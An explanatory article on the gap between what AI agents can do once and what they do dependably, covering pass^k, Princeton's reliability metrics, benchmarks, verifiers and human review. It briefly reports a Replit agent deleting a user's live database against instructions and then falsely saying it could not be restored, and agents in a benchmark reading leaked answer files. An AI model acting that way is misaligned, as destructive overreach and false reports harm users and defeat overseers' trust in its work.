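# The capability–reliability gap: why AI demos differ from dependable deployment

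## The claim: doing a task once and doing it every time

The capability–reliability gap is the difference between what an AI system can do on at least some attempts and what it does dependably. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued since 2024 that this gap explains much of the difference between impressive AI demonstrations and products that people can rely on. Their argument is mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models compose text piece by piece and choose each piece partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one try and fail on the next.

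The plainest statement of the claim is in Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2024 article *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil). They wrote that a system that gets a task right 90% of the time is capable of the task but can't do it reliably, and that the techniques that got it to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%. Their example is an AI travel agent. An agent that books holidays to the correct destination nine times in ten can book holidays, but it would still fail as a product.

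Part of the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor gave is that customers expect a consumer product with AI in it to behave like other software, which does the same correct thing every time they press the button. The two suggested that developers were slow to see this because experts work around a chatbot's errors almost automatically. The other part is that perfect accuracy is intrinsically hard for any system that learns statistical patterns from data. Ad targeting, fraud detection and weather forecasting all succeeded without it because they only had to beat the previous method. So 90% accuracy may be excellent or hopeless, depending on the use.

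The technical part of the claim is the less certain of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor offered no proof of a ceiling on reliability, and called it an open question whether engineers can build deterministic systems out of components that behave randomly. No human travel agent is 100% reliable either. The practical question is how far past 90% a system can get, and at what cost.

### How the argument developed

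The idea had appeared a month earlier in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which criticised how researchers test AI agents. In this literature, an agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools such as a browser, a database or a code runner. Kapoor and colleagues consider a system more of an agent the less supervision it needs and the more complicated its surroundings are. Researchers usually compare agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

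The paper is mostly about cost, shortcuts and reproducibility. The post that announced it, AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, gave reliability more prominence. It described language models as already capable of many tasks people want an assistant to do, but too unreliable to make successful products, and partly blamed this unreliability for recent product failures. The post had just discussed the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, two gadgets whose makers had promised to free people from their phones but which turned out slow and unreliable.

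Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) briefly described this gap in the introduction to *AI Snake Oil*, where they called the progress of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) "genuine and remarkable" but the resulting products "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse". Their main target, though, was predictive AI, software that is supposed to foresee whether a defendant will reoffend or a patient will recover, and they argued that it often doesn't work at all. The chapter outline in AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* lists no chapter devoted to the gap.

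Kapoor defined the terms more precisely the following year in a talk to software engineers, *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, 2025). According to the talk's written summary, capability is what a model can do at least once across many attempts, and reliability is getting the answer right consistently. He imagined an assistant that orders food correctly 80% of the time. Someone who used it every day for a week would have about a one-in-five chance of getting seven correct meals. Kapoor described the engineer's job as closing the gap between roughly 90%, or one failure in ten, and the "five nines" that engineers ask of dependable systems (99.999%, or one failure in a hundred thousand).

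In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they called the gap "a major barrier" to useful agents. The gap was also one of their reasons for expecting economic change to take decades.

None of this means the abilities are fake. The April essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. A September 2025 guide to the essay, published in AI as Normal Technology, objects to readers who took it for AI scepticism and to those who warmed to its view after a disappointing model release. The essay's view is that effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a new benchmark record nor a disappointing release settles whether it is right. The disagreement is about what a benchmark record implies for practical use.

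### Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

The main score on most benchmarks is accuracy, the share of tasks a system solves in a single attempt, also written pass@1. Two other measures come from letting the system try each task several times.

The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run every candidate program against tests and keep one that passes. The failures then waste little more than computing time. The other measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where each attempt serves a different customer and nobody can discard the failed attempts.

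For a single task with a fixed success rate p, and attempts that do not influence one another, the formulas are short:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 1 both formulas reduce to p, so a one-attempt score cannot distinguish capability from reliability. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any p above zero, while pass^k approaches zero for any p below 100%. Capability in Kapoor's sense is therefore a low bar. A system that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 99% chance of at least one success in 500.

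Because p is unknown in practice, Yao and colleagues estimate the measures by running a task n times and counting the successes, c. To estimate pass^k, they divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n, then average the result over tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but that shortcut overstates pass^k on average.

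Two imaginary agents show what accuracy hides. Agent A always solves 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and never solves the other 20. Agent B solves each of the 100 tasks 80% of the time, at random. Their scores after eight attempts at every task are:

| | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | nearly 100% | about 17% |

A leaderboard would rank agents A and B equally. B is more capable, since it can do every task on the list. But a business could learn which 20 tasks not to give A and hand it the rest, while it couldn't safely leave any task to B. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy's inability to distinguish such agents as one reason to measure reliability separately.

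Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair, and the agent has to follow the shop's rules and make the right changes in its database. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has given the customer all the information the task requires. Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly, keeping the customer's request the same while the wording of the conversation varied. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of mid-2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

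The formulas show that this drop can't be pure randomness, though it is often read that way. GPT-4o's pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had been like agent B, with a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had been like agent A. The actual result of 25% means that it almost always succeeded on some tasks, rarely on others, and inconsistently on the rest. The model is long out of date, but the measure is still in use. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the test for Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to score consistency alone. On that scale, agent A would get a perfect 1 and agent B 0.64.

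Under these formulas, capability and reliability are only partly separate, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of them as "somewhat orthogonal". Raising agent B's success rate from 80% to 99% raises its pass^8 from 17% to 92%. Better models are therefore more reliable in the loose sense of succeeding more often. But the last few percentage points, which hardly move a benchmark score, make a large difference to someone who needs eight successes in a row.

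### Why a demo resembles pass@k

A company that releases a video of its agent chooses which run to show. Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time and the team records ten takes. The chance that at least one take succeeds is 97%, and a viewer who sees only a successful take learns just that p is greater than zero. The presenter can also choose the task. Agent A would look perfect in any number of live demonstrations if the presenter knew beforehand which 80 tasks to pick from.

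Even an honest, unedited demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because it is a single attempt. Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years on self-driving cars at Tesla, remembers a perfect early ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014. He concluded that the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time", he said in an interview quoted in Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. A car that makes a serious mistake on one trip in a hundred would seem just as good to 99 passengers out of a hundred, but no city could let it carry the public. Karpathy calls this the "demo-to-product gap" and thinks it is very large for some kinds of work. It may be small for others. For example, a demo of a tool that drafts birthday messages is probably a fair guide to the product.

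### Chains of steps

Reliability is harder to achieve for agents, because one task may contain many steps that all have to succeed. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete the task 90% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

In a July 2024 post, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a flight-booking agent that calls a language model dozens of times, with a 2% chance of error at each call, and judged that such a system would be "completely useless". With two dozen calls it would work 62% of the time, and with three dozen, 48%. "Useless" is fair for an agent that spends a stranger's money without supervision, but it seems too strong for one that proposes an itinerary the traveller checks before paying.

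The calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, which is often false. Programming agents are the clearest exception. Kapoor and colleagues describe several that run the code they have written, see which tests it fails, and then debug it or try another approach. If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and it completes the 100-step chain about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Kapoor and colleagues doubted, however, that self-correction explained agents' scores at the time, because simply retrying did about as well on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they instead cluster in a few confusing cases, more of the agent's runs will be free of errors than the calculation predicts.

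So the product of the step rates is a good guide only where errors go unnoticed or cannot be undone. In programming, a failed test reveals the error, and the agent can try again. An agent that books a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city gets no such signal and cannot undo the purchase, so flight booking supports the argument better than programming would have. How much an agent can repair depends on whether a program or a human reviewer can check its work.

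### Two other reasons that scores and demos mislead

People often run the gap together with two different problems, and the remedies are not the same.

One is leakage, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, or when developers tune an agent on the same tasks they later report. The score then overstates how well the system handles new tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that many agent benchmarks had too few hidden tasks to catch this, and some had none, so developers could build in shortcuts without intending to. Repeating the test doesn't reveal leakage, because an agent that has in effect memorised the answers may have a pass^8 of 100% on the benchmark and still fail on new tasks.

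The test may also not resemble the job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the April 2025 essay points out that the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, far more than the practical skills of a lawyer. A model could pass the exam every time and still be a poor lawyer. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Narayanan, in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank, lists this and the capability–reliability gap as separate reasons why testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

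When an AI product disappoints in real use, it can be hard to tell why. In a 2025 talk, Kapoor cited a trial of Devin, which its maker, Cognition, had announced as an "AI software engineer". Devin's strong results on a coding benchmark had impressed investors. The research company Answer.ai then tried Devin on 20 of its own tasks over a month, and Devin succeeded at three. The cause might be unreliability, leakage, or a benchmark unlike the work Answer.ai wanted done, and we can't tell which from one try at each task. Running each task eight times would at least have shown whether Devin was failing at random or was unable to do most of them.

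## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Repeating a task shows whether an agent is consistent. A business deciding whether to deploy the agent would also want to know whether odd wording makes it perform worse, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much damage its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, tried to measure all four in a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They found that over two years, accuracy had improved rapidly but reliability had improved only slightly. The strength of that finding depends on how they scored reliability.

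### Four dimensions from safety engineering

The group surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking judge their systems, and found the same four concerns under different names:

- Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. US aviation regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic.
- Robustness means getting gradually worse, rather than collapsing, when conditions deteriorate. Aircraft sensors have to pass tests in extreme temperatures, vibration and turbulence.
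- Predictability means that people can foresee failures, ideally because the system signals its own doubts. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that failures do limited harm. The aviation target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Traditional reliability engineering defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that they can't yet apply this definition to agents, because nobody knows what mix of requests an agent will meet and people disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, they might disagree about whether an agent failed if it issued the correct refund but skipped the identity check. The researchers therefore offer their measures as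 a working substitute until the theory is better developed.

### From dimensions to numbers

The paper splits the four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. One of them, outcome consistency, is measured by running the same task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if 80% succeed, and 0 if half succeed. The imaginary agents A and B both had 80% accuracy, but A scores 1 and B, whose failures are random, scores 0.36. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the cost from run to run.

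Each robustness metric is accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

To measure predictability, the testers have the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures how closely those ratings match the actual success rate. The testers group tasks by stated confidence, average the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The testers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, so guesswork gives 0.5. An agent that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help anyone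 decide which answers to check. A third metric, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They want users to treat safety as a hard requirement instead. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. This score can hide the same danger. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits trivial violations on 4%.

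### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The group used two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that people usually find easy but that require an assistant to browse the web, read files or run code. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. Other researchers had found wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

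Each agent attempted every task five times. The testers turned off random word choice in models that allowed it, but small numerical differences on the servers still made results vary. They used GPT-4o to write five rewordings of each instruction, with realistic typos and abbreviations. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls to outside tools.

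On the group's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the 24 months, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents have fewer ways to go wrong with τ-bench's fixed tools and rules than on the open web.

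The agents handled technical faults well, with 12 of the 15 keeping at least 95% of their accuracy. They handled rewording less well, scoring from 0.76 to 0.96. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a different web search and never recover. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench.

Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for identifying its mistakes. Even on τ-bench, accuracy hardly rose for most models when their least confident answers were set aside.

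Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The paper attributes this to larger models knowing more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, though the order varied.

Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, an Arachne Mag commentary, the paper's charts show medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7, or about two and three of the 26 tasks, respectively.

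### Two corrections since the preprint

The group published a preprint in early 2026, and some of its numbers are still in circulation. Princeton's *Methodology* page from March has the original formula for outcome consistency, which divided the variance of a task's runs by p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. But the formula used sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a wider population. With five runs, sample variance is 1.25 times p(1 − p) whenever the runs disagree, so the formula gave −0.25 and the code raised it to zero. A task with four successes in five therefore scored the same as one with two in five, and the metric amounted to the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

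Four readers reported the error. AI as Normal Technology had announced outcome consistency of 30% to 75% for the preprint's 14 models, but that range is on the old scale. The scores on the corrected dashboard range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The group also found that agents had access to GAIA's answers. A file in the agent's own folder contained the correct answer, and agents went directly to websites that hosted the answer list. File names also revealed which benchmark was running. The final version blocks all three leaks and adds a missing software component, without which the agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet.

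### How separate from accuracy is it?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. The formulas don't fully support that.

An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, at 16.7%, scores 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. A developer whose models improved from nearly always failing to succeeding half the time could therefore see consistency fall. This may partly explain why small models look consistent. Above 50%, higher accuracy tends to raise the score instead. Whatever the pattern of failures, the lowest possible score is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%.

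The Brier score depends on accuracy even more. If an agent declares itself 90% confident about everything, its ratings carry no information, yet its Brier score is 0.35 if it gets 20% of tasks right and 0.83 if it gets 80% right. On the dashboard, the least and most accurate agents have Brier scores of 0.43 and 0.81, and that gap accounts for nearly four-fifths of the difference in their overall reliability. Some of the small measured gain in reliability therefore probably reflects higher accuracy.

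Robustness scores, by contrast, had little room to rise. Twelve of the 15 agents, including the least accurate one, score at least 0.92. The fault test may have been mild. In the paper's code outline, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If the real code worked that way, only about 2% of calls ended in an error the agent had to handle.

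This makes it risky to compare the slopes of the two trends. A very weak agent can score near zero on accuracy but still scores about 0.7 on reliability. It is fairer to compare how far each measure falls short of a perfect score. From the least to the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls from 83% to 20%, a factor of four, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of two. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the headline chart suggests.

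An open review of the preprint on PREreview also objected to the equal weighting, since a bank cares far more about rule-breaking than about variable running costs, and questioned whether overlapping metrics count the same quality twice. It criticized the reliance on agents' own confidence ratings and on a language model to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that they tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They defend the confidence ratings as the only method available to ordinary customers, who can't see inside the models. They also say they settled the list of metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that made progress look slow.

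One objection is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. The researchers reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. Below that level, agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability as much as A and B do. In their post on the preprint, the researchers wrote that reliability stops being a separate concern at three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999% accuracy) for high-stakes autonomous work, and doubted that agents based on language models were on course to get there. That threshold is their judgment rather than a test result. The faults of the combined score don't change the fact that equally accurate agents can differ in reliability, but the individual metrics show these differences better.

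### Are failures scattered or concentrated?

Many other benchmarks now report pass^k, which helps check the Princeton result. If an agent's measured pass^k is well above p^k, where p is its accuracy, its failures are concentrated in certain tasks, as they were in GPT-4o's early τ-bench results.

The check works only if someone repeated the tasks. Rivet, an accounting firm that builds its own AI tools, seems to have calculated the pass^5 figures in its *TaxBench* rather than measured them. GPT-5.5 Pro averages about 78% accuracy on the benchmark's questions, which are drawn from client work, and has a pass^5 of 29%. Every pass^5 figure on the page matches the fifth power of the accuracy beside it to within 0.2 percentage points. If the figures were calculated this way, they contain no information beyond accuracy. Rivet's own example suggests that measured figures would be higher. Most models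 wrongly told a client that New York doesn't follow a federal tax break on the sale of certain shares, and Rivet called them "consistent, confident, and incorrect".

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to banking, with 97 tasks in which agents have to search 698 documents for the rules and even the tools they need. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its latest figures (*τ-knowledge*, 2026) that GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. The pass^4 figure equals 20 of the 97 tasks, which is consistent with a direct count, and is about ten times the 2% obtained by raising the accuracy to the fourth power.

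Several benchmarks cover newer models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 20 trials of each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. *BizAgentBench* (2026) requires agents to follow the proper process as well as reach the goal, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers work in customer-management software.

| Benchmark | Model | k | Accuracy | p^k | Measured pass^k |
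|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench banking (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37.4% | 2% | 20.6% |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Kimi K3 | 20 | 57.4% | under 0.01% | 17.6% |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 61.3% | 23% | 40.0% |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 85.5% | 63% | 78.2% |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 83.3% | 58% | 73.5% |

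In every row, failures are concentrated in particular tasks much more than chance would produce. Claude Opus 5 completed about 241 of the 507 business tasks on all 20 attempts. It succeeded about 36% of the time on the rest, and on many of those its results varied from one attempt to the next. This pattern is better for a business than failures spread evenly across tasks, but only if the business can tell in advance which tasks the agent will complete reliably. Faulty tasks also inflate the concentration, because an agent will fail every attempt at a task whose answer key is wrong.

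The banking results also complicate the claim that reliability lags, because consistency improved faster than accuracy. Between GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark came out, and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4%, while pass^4 more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%, though Sierra had changed the search tools in between. Accuracy has since risen further, to 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, which is first on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard.

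The most capable of the newest models is not always the most reliable. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November test of programming in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only nine. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest total score, yet it varied most from run to run on individual tasks, because the differences cancelled out in the total. A stable benchmark score therefore does not show that an agent performs consistently on each task.

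*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) took tasks with recorded passes and repeated them five times. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 68 of 180 recorded passes moved to a different score band. The share of passes that satisfied all of the paper's checks rose from 47% for Claude Opus 5 to 57% for Opus 5.5, and from 11% for one GPT model to 38% for another, but the samples were too small for either comparison to be conclusive.

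Low accuracy on a hard benchmark is a different problem from unreliability, because a model that can rarely do the work at all lacks capability. Arachne Mag lists ten recent benchmarks as evidence of unreliability, but several of the scores it cites measure only accuracy, including Claude Fable 5's 3% on a test of long office projects.

### What better benchmarks would need

Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks to run each task several times, reword the instructions, and change the test environment by renaming fields or injecting faults. They also want testers to repeat the tests as models and software change. Changing the tasks would make it harder for agents to look up answers. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, argued against relying on accuracy alone in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency.

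Recent work has begun to adopt some of these practices. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports pass@3, accuracy and pass^3, and many models' scores fall by half or two-thirds from pass@3 to pass^3. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses many of the Princeton measures but does not combine them into one score. Testers instead set a minimum for each measure before the runs begin, which avoids the weighting problem and prevents a strong result on one measure from offsetting a dangerous result on another.

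A large gap between pass@k and accuracy can also guide developers, because it shows that a model can find some solutions but not consistently. Further training might make the model find them more often. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what such training can achieve.

None of these benchmarks could confirm the very high success rates that the Princeton group considers necessary. An agent that succeeds in all of 20 attempts could still have a failure rate of almost 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on a given kind of task, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Showing 99.999% would take about 300,000.

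## How unreliable systems are made usable: retries, checking and human review

An AI system that is right 90% of the time can still be part of a dependable product if a verifier catches the other 10%. The verifier may be a program, another model or a person. How well this works depends on how often the verifier lets a wrong answer through and how much time and money checking takes.

### Retrying until an answer passes

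The simplest method is to retry until the verifier accepts an answer. With a perfect verifier, the user gets a right answer whenever at least one attempt is right, so the user's success rate is pass@k.

Most verifiers make mistakes, and the harmful kind is the false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose that 30% of attempts are right, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts it accepts the 30 right answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 81% of the time (30/37). Allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of getting an accepted answer from 37% to 99%, but the accepted answer is still right only 81% of the time. If p is the success rate of one attempt and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then:

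- share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of retries doesn't appear in the formula. To get from 81% to 99%, developers would need a verifier that accepts only about one in 230 wrong answers, or a system that is right 91% of the time to begin with.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They had the models of the time write many solutions to short programming problems, accepted the programs that passed each problem's original tests, and then ran those programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. One program, which was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole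 numbers. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

Accepted answers also got worse as retries went on, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where right answers are rare. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on half its tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, with the same verifier as before. After one attempt at each task, 90% of the accepted answers are right, but with unlimited retries the share falls to 67%.

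Stroebl and colleagues then assumed that each wrong program that was accepted did four times as much harm as a right one did good. Under that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The decline was much slower for some families of models than for others, and they couldn't find out why.

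Narrow tests are still a problem, even though newer models write far better code. Arachne Mag cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 programming tasks built around real security vulnerabilities. The top system, which uses Claude Fable 5, scored 72.6% for working code and 29% for secure code. A verifier that checked only whether the code worked would have accepted a lot of insecure code.

More verifiers may help. A reader who commented on the Arachne Mag article suggested managing unreliable AI with more AI, just as software companies manage unreliable programmers by adding testers and reviewers. If a second verifier also accepted 10% of wrong answers, but made its mistakes independently of the first, the answers accepted by both in the 30% example would be right 98% of the time. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would add nothing. The commenter proposed using different models that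 share little context, which matters because two copies of one model may well misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

### When a human check is worth the cost

For many tasks, only a person can check the output well. The same system may be suitable for augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, but not for automation, where nobody does.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Handing it to an AI system takes 5 minutes, checking the result takes 15, and the person has to redo 10% of the outputs in full. With checking, each task takes an average of 5 + 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 minutes, less than half the time it takes by hand. If nobody checks the outputs and each error takes 1,000 minutes to fix, the average rises to 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 105 minutes, longer than doing the task without AI.

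Unattended use beats doing the task by hand only if errors cost less than 55 minutes per task on average. With errors at 1,000 minutes each, that requires a success rate above 94.5%. With errors at 100,000 minutes each, it requires 99.945%. The bar is higher still if the alternative is reviewed use, which is usually the choice a business faces:

| Cost of one error | Success rate at which unattended use beats doing it by hand | Success rate at which unattended use beats reviewed use |
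|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8.3% | any |
| 1,000 minutes | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| 100,000 minutes | 99.945% | 99.985% |

So no single success rate makes a system ready for automation. If an error is no worse than having to redo the task, checking wastes time. In this example, using the system with review beats manual work whenever the system succeeds more than one time in three, which helps explain how systems that fail often can still be useful.

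The example assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses one error in ten, a task with review takes about 35 minutes on average when each missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, but over 1,000 minutes when each wastes 100,000. High-stakes tasks therefore need a reliable reviewer as well as a reliable system.

Checking also has to be quicker than doing the work. Arachne Mag reports that in a survey of 81,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, the most common worry about AI was unreliability, a category that included "verification burden defeating the purpose". People could save time by checking only the outputs that an agent rates as low-confidence, but agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide to which outputs are wrong.

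### How companies deploy agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most companies keep their agents under close control. The study interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Among those who answered each question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. People were the main users of 92.5% of the agents, and 74% of respondents relied on people to check outputs.

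The last two figures measure different things, because the people an agent serves don't necessarily check its work. Outside customers, who were served by 40% of the systems, may not recognize a wrong answer. The question about checking had only 31 responses. The data come from April to November 2025, and many of the respondents came through the researchers' networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

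In the interviews, teams described reliability as their biggest problem in development. They dealt with it mostly by limiting what the agent could do. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Some teams had a model rate each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and spot-checked the rest.

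Self-driving cars became usable in a similar way. Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) recalls that Waymo began in a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix, with new roads on a grid and predictable sunshine. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Limiting where a system operates can make it reliable enough to release, and the data it then gathers can help its makers loosen the limits.

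Newer usage data suggest that people do loosen their checks on AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actions by agents that its customers built, along with sessions of its own programming agent, Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, but less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

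New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which suits programming because most mistakes there are easy to undo. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, but it sells these agents and used a Claude model to classify the data. The data end in early 2026, before the current models, so people may well give agents more freedom now.

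### Failures in use

Limiting an agent's access is safer than relying on instructions. In July 2025, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. The agent could not have deleted the database without permission to change it. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent works on from live ones.

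Human review can fail too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the signals in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but was no help in practice. This was leakage in a predictive model rather than an agent behaving inconsistently, but the doctors were still the human check, and reviewers who get too many false alerts can't give each one proper attention.

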